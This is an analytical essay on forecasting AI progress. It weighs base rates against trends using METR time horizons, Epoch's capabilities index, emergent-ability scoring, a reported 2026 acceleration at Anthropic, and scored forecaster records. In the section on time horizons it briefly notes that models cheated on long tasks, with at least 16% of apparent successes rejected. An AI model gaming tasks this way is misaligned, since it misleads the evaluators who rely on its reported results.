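Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, imagined an alien telling people in 1800 that new physics would one day let them build bombs that destroy cities, and asked how likely the first such bomb would be to destroy the Earth. He thought the history of ships and buildings would be almost no help in answering this, and that even very rough physics would be more useful. He felt the same about AI, because general intelligence had already taken over the world once, in the form of humans. He compared relying on the record of other technologies to standing in a bookshop and worrying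 that most shops don't sell books.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah would still start from how often past technologies made comparable jumps. If one in twenty had, he would begin with a 5% chance and change it as he learned more. Hearing that a bomb used entirely new physics would be a good reason to raise it. He saw no similar reason to raise it for AI, because he didn't see why the human brain was a different kind of thing from existing neural networks.

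The 5% comes from an outside view, but Shah's decision to stay near it comes from an inside view of brains and networks. Christiano made a similar judgement. He said he expected future progress in a field to resemble past progress in that field. This applies to general AI only if it belongs to the same field as current AI, and he thought it did because he saw mostly a difference of degree between them. His expectation that many competitors will pursue the right approach also goes beyond the historical record of jumps. Yudkowsky still grouped general AI with natural selection and humans, though he didn't treat so small a set as a proper outside view.

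Nate Soares, another of Yudkowsky's colleagues, said Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI still lacked large insights. In his account, Christiano thought the field already had nearly all the basic insights it needed. Christiano saw AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, as the field's equivalent of the Wright Flyer, with the slow work of making the invention useful still to be done. Yudkowsky thought that large insights were still missing and that progress could be very fast once somebody found them. We can't determine which of them is right about AI by counting past jumps.

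The record of ambitious start-ups is a reason not to trust the inside view too far. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, didn't see how he could give such a jump more than a 5% chance without also believing many start-ups that promise to revolutionise their industries, since their stories often sound plausible and depend on facts about physics too. He noted that the investor Peter Thiel had backed many such companies, and he didn't think any had come close to achieving its vision. Bensinger gives the best answer, which is that we already know general intelligence can transform the world, whereas most start-ups have no such precedent. But this is better evidence of how powerful AI could become than of how suddenly it will get there.

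Yudkowsky offered Steve Jobs as a counterexample to gradualism. If ability were distributed smoothly across people, he argued, Apple should have found someone 90% as good as Jobs to replace him. Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in the discussion, replied that people who are exceptional in several ways at once are extremely rare. If three independent qualities each occur in one person in a thousand, only about eight people in the world have all three. Shulman preferred to use data on technology itself, and this led him to expect the leaders to be a few months to a few years ahead. That is a larger lead than Hanson's model implies, but far smaller than the centuries by which some records have jumped.

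Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought that past technologies could still help because they show how rare great leaps of insight are and how often people exaggerate the difference between new technologies and old ones. Bensinger answered that neither fact would help anyone calculate the power of a nuclear bomb. He is right about that, but how suddenly AI arrives also depends on how people discover and improve it, and Ngo's evidence is relevant to that process.

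Christiano made a prediction that people could test before anyone builds general AI. He expected progress in machine learning to become less jumpy as the field grew, and said that he could change his mind if it didn't. Yudkowsky was reluctant to make comparable predictions. His view allows for years of steady progress before a jump, so steady progress would count only weakly against it. Ocean liners, for example, had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when Alcock and Brown flew across the Atlantic.

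## Has AI advanced in jumps or along steady trends?

Broad measures of AI ability have mostly followed steady trends, with occasional changes of pace. The clearest recent jump came with the first reasoning models in 2024 and put AI about nine months ahead of its earlier trend, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. Progress has also been faster since then, which has mattered more than the jump itself. Individual tests often show far more abrupt progress, partly because of how they are scored.

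### Chess, images and Go

Chess has the longest record. AI Impacts examined ratings of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The largest departure from the trend came in 2008 and equaled about four years of progress.

In image recognition, the best entry in the annual ImageNet competition mislabelled 28.2% of pictures in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet cut this to 16.4% in 2012. At the earlier rate of 2.4 points a year, that improvement would have taken (25.8 − 16.4)/2.4 = 3.9 years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. This estimate is uncertain because the earlier rate is based on only two data points. The small lead also understates AlexNet's importance, since its success led most of the field to switch to deep neural networks.

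Yudkowsky's favourite example of a lump was AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017. After three days of playing only against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky was struck that one company's fairly simple design had overtaken centuries of human study so quickly. Hanson discounted it as one draw from a distribution whose shape we already roughly know.

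Hanson is right about the statistics, but his reply also limits what we can learn from chess, which is one smooth case among many possible ones. Language models are a better test because researchers can give the same model thousands of different tasks.

### Did abilities emerge suddenly?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. They collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and then improved sharply.

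All-or-nothing marking can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose that a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake spoils the answer. If mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct answer is *p*^10. Here is a series of models that improves by exactly ten percentage points per step each time:

| Model | Accuracy per step | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
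| A | 50% | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 2.8% |
| D | 80% | 10.7% |
| E | 90% | 34.9% |
| F | 100% | 100% |

The steps from A to B and from E to F are equally large, but the first adds half a point to the last column and the second adds 65. Someone who saw only that column would think little changed until model D.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that most reported jumps in ability came from the way the models were scored. When they measured how far GPT-3's sums were from the right answer, instead of whether every digit was correct, the improvement looked gradual. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two strict scoring methods. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them strictly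 enough.

The way tests are scored explains many of the sudden gains in language models' abilities, but some probably reflect a real change in what a model can do. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that several abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which they could predict from weaker models. But in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found tasks on which models stayed at chance level until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

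There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on either side of this dispute. First, the charts plot ability against the size of the model or the computation behind it, so a sharp rise on them need not be a sharp rise over time. Second, partial improvement doesn't help someone who needs the whole sum to be right, so for them the last column of the table is the one that matters.

### How long a task can AI finish?

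METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, avoids some of this trouble by measuring the length of task that a model can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

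Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *k* controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a one-half chance of success, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty by how long tasks take people, and the model usually works several times faster than a person.

If a model makes mistakes independently and gets each step right with probability *p*, its horizon, the number of steps it has an even chance of completing without a mistake, is ln 0.5/ln *p*. That is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the horizon about ten times longer, while the pass rate on ten-step tasks rises only from about 90% to 99%. Steady exponential growth in the horizon corresponds to errors per step falling by a constant percentage each year.

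METR (2026) put the doubling time of horizons at about 196 days for the whole record, which begins in 2019, but only 131 days for models since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 129 days for the fit current in October 2026, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. Horizons that double every 196 days grow 3.6-fold in a year, and those that double every 129 days grow sevenfold.

A single new model is weak evidence about jumps on this measure because its horizon can be very uncertain. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released six months later, had one of about 12 hours. If horizons double every 129 days, the trend from GPT-5 would have reached about six hours by then, half the estimate for Opus 4.6. But the newsletter Understanding AI gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which includes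 six hours.

In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it also warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A jump from, say, 20 hours to 200 that summer could therefore have gone largely undetected. Cheating makes the results on long tasks more uncertain. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

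### A jump and a change of pace

Ordinary tests also stop measuring improvement once models approach the maximum score. On MMLU, a widely used exam, Understanding AI reports scores of 32% for GPT-2, 44% for GPT-3, 86% for GPT-4 and 90% for GPT-4.1. No model can legitimately score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Progress therefore looks very fast in the middle of this range and nearly stops at the top, regardless of how fast the models are improving.

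Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting many tests on a single scale. They gave each model an ability and each test a difficulty, and assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between the two:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (ability − difficulty)))

The number *a* describes how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Because some models took both old and new tests, the method can compare models that never took the same test. The research group Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

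Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible shapes of progress on four measures. For each shape, Epoch fitted a curve to the data up to some date, predicted the following months and checked the errors. On three of the measures, including the index and METR's time horizons, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. (Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line there means exponential growth.)

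Epoch AI later updated the index with data accessed on 1 September 2026. Ordinary models had gained about 6 points a year, and reasoning models gained 14. We can use these two lines to separate the jump in level from the change in growth rate:

| Date | Old trend, extended | Reasoning models' trend | Lead at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 | 9 months |
| September 2025 | 139.0 | 151.5 | 23 months |
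| June 2026 | 143.7 | 162.0 | 34 months |

The jump was the 4.7-point gap in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. By June 2026 the gap had grown to 18 points. About a quarter of that came from the jump and three quarters from faster growth afterwards, which a forecaster watching only for a jump would have missed.

Epoch AI had earlier dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before any reasoning model came out. That analysis used data from the end of 2021 to the end of 2025 and found that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to 15, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio between them. Epoch's method helps explain the early date. It required the two trend lines to meet, which rules out a jump, so the faster line had to start early to reach the later scores. If we extend the two lines in the newer data backwards, they cross in about February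 2024.

The evidence for this acceleration has weaknesses. The earlier analysis had only 17 record-setting models, and Epoch did not compare its bent line with a smooth exponential curve. In the later comparison, several smoothly accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well as the pair of lines did. The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result, so progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

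Points on the index are also not a natural unit like hours or dollars, so stretching the lower part of the scale would make the same models show less acceleration. Time horizons, which do have a natural unit, also began to grow faster. This is some evidence that the acceleration is real, but both measures are biased towards software.

### Did the pace change again in 2026?

In November 2026, after an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, the estimated speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic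 Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

Before this report, people disagreed partly about whether AI had jumped ahead or started progressing faster. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line through its earlier models. That line was rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview might simply have been a larger model that used more computation than usual, in which case later models could fall back towards a slower pace.

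The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the evidence no longer fits a single step, because Anthropic's unreleased models continue the steeper trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI), he grants that one could argue from public models alone for a jump at Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. METR was also confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for most of it by October 2026.

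Outsiders can check only some of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Epoch's public data partly support it. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast, between Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But the second rate drops to 17 points a year if the period is extended to the end of August, since no newer Claude model in the data had beaten Fable 5 by then. Some of the gain was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, which was ahead in September 2025.

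The best score from any developer stayed close to a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, with no second change of pace. At the end of August the record was still Fable 5's 162.5, slightly below the trend's 165. So there is fairly good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but so far little sign in public models that the whole frontier did.

The measured speed-up is also much smaller than the one staff describe. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. If they are roughly right, most of that extra output did not turn into faster progress, which would make sense if other parts of the work, such as waiting for experiments, hold research back. The employees may also have misjudged their productivity, as the students misjudged when they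 would finish their theses.

### From 2.5% to 41% in a year

The sharpest recent rise in scores is on freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as design, video and architecture. A project counted as a success only if the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at high effort, a sixteenfold rise in about thirteen months.

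Marking is again all-or-nothing, because a client can't use an animation in which nine scenes work and the tenth is broken. Suppose, for illustration, that every project has ten parts, all of which must be good enough. An agent that succeeds on 2.5% of projects would get each part right with probability 0.025^(1/10), or 69%, and one that succeeds on 41.3% would get each part right 92% of the time. The failure rate per part would then have fallen from 31% to 8%. That is a nearly fourfold improvement, which is fast for one year but much smaller than the sixteenfold rise in the project success rate.

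The same reasoning shrinks the gap between rival models. In Anthropic's results, its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%, roughly half of Fable 5.2's score. In the ten-part version, they get 86% of parts right and Fable 5.2 gets 92%.

We can also ask what steady progress would have looked like on this test. Suppose that projects differ in difficulty along a normal curve and that an agent completes every project below its own level. A score of 2.5% puts the agent 1.96 standard deviations below the average project, and 41.3% puts it 0.22 below. It therefore gained 1.74 standard deviations. If ability had risen by the same amount in every such period, the scores would run

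0.01%, 2.5%, 41%, 94%.

Progress in the first period would not have shown up in the scores, since 0.01% of 240 projects is less than one project. The scores would then surge and level off, even though the underlying pace hadn't changed. We can't determine from two scores whether ability rose steadily, and the spread of difficulty might be nothing like a normal curve. But the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is not by itself evidence of a jump in ability or of acceleration.

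Employers pay for finished work, so the economic effect of AI may follow the pass rate on whole tasks more closely than accuracy on each part. The amount of work that AI can take over can rise very suddenly even while its ability rises smoothly. More or less the same thing happened when aircraft gained enough range to cross the Atlantic.

### Are the causes lumpy?

A steady trend can still come from a few large inventions, so we also have to look at what goes into AI.

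Developers can improve a model by using more computation or by using it better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better methods, usually called algorithmic progress, had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, fewer than outsiders had typically estimated. Kaplan still thought computation was perhaps the most important resource for research, presumably because researchers need it to find better methods.

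Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that is right, a level of ability that takes 10^26 operations this year will take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year. The rate is an average inferred from models' scores, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from many small improvements or a few large ones.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much individual ideas had contributed to training efficiency, which by an earlier estimate rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When they removed well-known improvements from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Including other improvements from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

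Most of the rest came from the switch to transformers from an older kind of network, the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. For the amounts of computation in use in 2017, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 77-fold advantage. The choice of training procedure seemed to give about the same benefit at every scale. In all, they could account for a nearly 7,000-fold gain, more than half of it from the transformer.

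This is an example of one large step producing a smooth trend. Suppose a new design's advantage over the old one doubles each time developers increase computation tenfold, which they do every eighteen months. Over nine years, the advantage doubles six times and becomes 64 times as large. Anyone who measured efficiency against the old design would see steady progress of nearly 60% a year, even though nobody had invented anything since the new design.

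Nobody trains LSTMs at today's largest scales, so the study's biggest gains are extrapolated from small experiments. The share attributed to the transformer also depends on comparing it with the LSTM, and a different starting design would give a different answer. As with Newcomen's engine, the growth credited to the founding invention also required other people to build ever larger machines. The study covers basic training on text, not the later training that produced reasoning models.

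Even so, it counts against the view that progress in AI consists almost entirely of small pieces, and it fits the modest rise in the concentration of citations since 2017. Reasoning models also count against that view, since one broad change of method seems to have coincided with a doubling of the pace of progress.

Neither the transformer nor the reasoning model gave its inventor a long lead. Google researchers published the transformer, and OpenAI built GPT-3 on it. OpenAI kept the details of its first reasoning models secret, but its lead still lasted only a few months. Its o1-preview, released in September 2024, scored 135.8 on Epoch AI's index. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed 130 days later with R1, which scored 139.7.

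## Which kind of forecast has done better on AI so far?

Forecasters who extended AI's recent trends have so far done better than those who compared AI with earlier disappointments, although both could claim to take the outside view. Inside-view forecasts have a mixed record, with one remarkable success and several clear misses. The evidence is limited to a few dozen questions, mostly about test scores, and many outcomes depended on the same advances in language models.

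### Another boom like the others?

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. One of his reasons was the base rate from earlier AI booms, which he placed in the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s. The excitement of 2019 reminded him of those booms. Each time, people had pointed to impressive demonstrations, but human-level AI had not followed.

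Three failures are only weak evidence that the next boom will fail. Laplace's rule would give it a 1/(3 + 2), or 20%, chance of success. The rule starts from a generous 50% chance for an untried venture, but even a forecaster who gave the first boom only a 10% chance would give the fourth 1/(3 + 10), or about 8%.

The figure of a century came from a calculation Hanson had made in 2012, using AI researchers' estimates of their progress. This method is closer to extending a trend. If researchers thought, for example, that their field had covered a tenth of the distance to human ability in twenty years, the rest would take 180 years at the same pace. The result depends on how well they judged the whole distance, and it assumes the pace won't change.

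Nobody can confirm a forecast of "at least a century" for a very long time, although an early arrival would refute it. But the current boom looks less like the earlier ones than it did in 2019, because it no longer depends mainly on demonstrations. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $20 billion by the time of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Hanson also said he would be very surprised if any AI researcher with broad experience thought human-level AI was close. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that by April 2026 some researchers at AI companies were predicting, in public and in private, that AI would soon automate AI research. They may be biased towards early dates, as people trying to build AGI seem to have been in the past.

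### Superforecasters and AI experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in AI or another relevant field, and others were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to be settled. On four questions about AI, the two groups gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

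| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns:

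2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

The results would then favour the experts' view of AI by 65 to 1. But all four answers depended on how fast language models improved. If we treat the four questions as one, the typical ratio is only about 2.8 to 1, which is weak evidence.

The experts may also just have been more optimistic about their own fields. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more. Their optimism helped them on AI but hurt them on climate technology, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

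An earlier contest to forecast AI test scores had a similar result. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran it from 2021 to 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the outcome. Superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

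The superforecasters could use any method in both contests, so neither is a clean test of base rates. Forecasts from the 2022 tournament can, however, be compared with two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Over the 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median forecast of the whole group may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

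The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change works well for those questions, but it would have worked very poorly for AI test scores, which rose a great deal. A trend forecast would at least have predicted large gains.

### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky gave probabilities for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records Christiano's as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold level. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes one of the model's developers as saying it worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or the internet.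 Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had won the bet.

They had agreed to score the bet in bits, with one bit for giving the outcome twice the probability the other did. Yudkowsky therefore scored log₂(16/8), or one bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have scored log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. The bet covered only one event, and both had thought it unlikely. A forecaster who said 50% would have scored better than either of them.

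The bet's result is also hard to credit to a forecasting method. Christiano wrote that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Yudkowsky had spent less time on his estimate. Christiano also thought an AI gold medal would be little evidence against steady progress in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving. Still, he expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40% if he lost.

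Christiano was more confident that AI would not solve the contest's hardest problem by 2025, putting the chance that it would at 4%. He was right, because the models that reached gold level in 2025 all failed on problem 6, according to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

One reader, who had been on the jury of a similar contest, based a forecast on how a machine might solve the problems. The reader argued that existing algebra programs could probably handle geometry, which might be worth a third of the marks, and that a machine could then win gold by solving an easy problem and one or two of medium difficulty. The reader was right that winning gold would be much easier than solving the hardest problem. But OpenAI's model won gold with general methods and written proofs, not a specialised geometry program, so a forecast based on a mechanism can get the outcome right even if the mechanism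 turns out to be different.

### A story about 2026

Kokotajlo, who wanted people to stop saying "outside view", published a detailed forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He wrote it as a story, one year at a time, and kept asking what the obvious next step would be. He expected that once models could predict text well, developers would train them to chat, then train them to write long notes to themselves before answering, and later have several models check each other's work. The forecast was mostly an inside view, but he also extended trends in model size, partly from Cotra's research.

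*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier predictions with him. He expected training runs to cost over $100 million by 2023, and they did. He predicted that in 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer before answering, which describes reasoning models well. He correctly predicted capable AI assistants for 2026. He also foresaw American restrictions on selling chips to China, but expected them in 2024, and they came in 2022.

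He did worse outside AI. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate systems for different political groups by 2026, which did not happen. Even within AI, he got one important mechanism wrong. He expected developers to create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mainly used programming, mathematics and web research.

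This is the most impressive single forecast in the record, but it is unclear how much it supports Kokotajlo's method. He and Collier graded it in conversation and gave it no numerical score. Kokotajlo thinks he was lucky to get so many of the years right. People also remember the forecast because it turned out well. He mentioned others who had reasoned about AI in detail and wrongly expected AGI by now, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A fair test would collect all the detailed AI scenarios that people wrote in 2021, including the forgotten ones.

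### Scored predictions for 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters who followed AI closely no longer seemed to underestimate its test scores. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that 421 people took between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the AI Futures Project, reports that their combined forecasts were about right on tests, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it was 81%. They underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

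OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which gave later respondents an advantage. Cotra had answered about a week before the announcement. The model raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from about 2% to 24%. In Planned Obsolescence, she reports that FrontierMath was the only test on which she had been too cautious.

Her largest error was on revenue, which she expected to rise from a yearly rate of $4.5 billion to $17 billion by December 2025. It reached $30.5 billion. Part of this error may have come from the survey's starting figure. If revenue was $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, as a friend of hers calculated, the percentage growth she predicted would have given about $24 billion. Even so, these results contradict the common view that forecasters underestimate test scores and overestimate commercial use.

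*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, combined trends with a causal model of how AI might speed up AI research. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, estimated that overall progress on their numerical measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August the AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo founded, had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

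That average combines very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached only 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. But OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction.

The forecasters' own grade for their prediction of METR's time horizons depends on the version of the forecast. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as on the graph they first published, which contained a mistake, and 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the model they had meant to show.

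### Which part of the trend?

Anyone who extends METR's trend has to decide how far back to start. In six months, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to about 4.3 hours at the whole record's doubling time of 196 days, or about 6 hours at the recent doubling time of 129 days. Only the faster trend reaches the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6, though METR calculated both doubling times partly from later models.

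The AI Futures Project had to make this choice without hindsight. Until early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. In April, the project reported that Kokotajlo had shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, partly because new models had kept to the faster trend. Forecasters who extended a long trend gave too much weight to earlier, slower progress, as did those who relied on base rates, but their error was much smaller.

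Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 also mostly extend trends. She expected the longest time horizon to grow from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours. A year of growth at the slower rate would give about 17 hours, and a year at the faster rate about 34. This forecast may be impossible to score, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index is easier to check. She started from the record of 154, added 15.5 points for a year's growth and predicted 169. A straight line between those scores reaches about 164 at the end of August 2026, when the actual record was 162.5.

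### How far apart are forecasters now?

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how much forecasts from a causal model can change. In December 2025, *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Coding counts as fully automated when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

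In August the group added a simpler method. It starts with how many times faster AI makes programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo thought programmers were twice as fast, that the doubling time was 5 months, and that full automation would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The wait is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 21 months,

which gives about May 2028. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for the current speed-up was 1.04. Starting from there, the same formula gives 44 months, or early 2030.

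Estimates from this method, from time horizons and from company revenue all gave similar dates, which made the AI Futures Project somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledges that they may have chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed.

Then, in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI's own help was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI forecaster, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz.

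The update reports that all its authors now think AI will likely be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Their simplest method assumes that progress continues at its recent rate without accelerating further, and it has the first milestone arriving by the end of 2027. Their causal model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up.

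The update rests heavily on a single METR report that outsiders can only partly check. The group's dates also moved several years later and then most of the way back in about a year and a half. It is reasonable to treat any one date as uncertain by at least a few years.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They found that experts disagreed about the economic effects mainly because they expected different things from highly capable AI, and less because of when they expected it to arrive. Two people could therefore make the same accurate forecasts of AI test scores and still expect very different economic growth. Higher scores would not settle their disagreement, because it concerns matters such as how much the tasks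 that machines can't do would hold back the rest of the economy.

Base rates and trends also give different forecasts of economic growth. Kokotajlo complained to Collier that many economists dismiss growth above 10% a year as unprecedented. He argued that the growth rate itself has risen over history, and that rabbits and grass can multiply within weeks. Collier replied that at almost any moment in the past it would have been correct to predict that no industrial revolution was coming. Her rule has by far the better record if we count every moment equally, but it could never have identified the moment when one was coming. Kokotajlo's trend depends on growth rates from before the slowdown of recent decades, so AI's good record of following its own trends doesn't show that economic growth will follow his.

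In a survey in April and May 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

The next questions from the 2022 tournament will be settled in 2030. Some are about the economy, such as how many people in rich countries will be working or looking for work. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.
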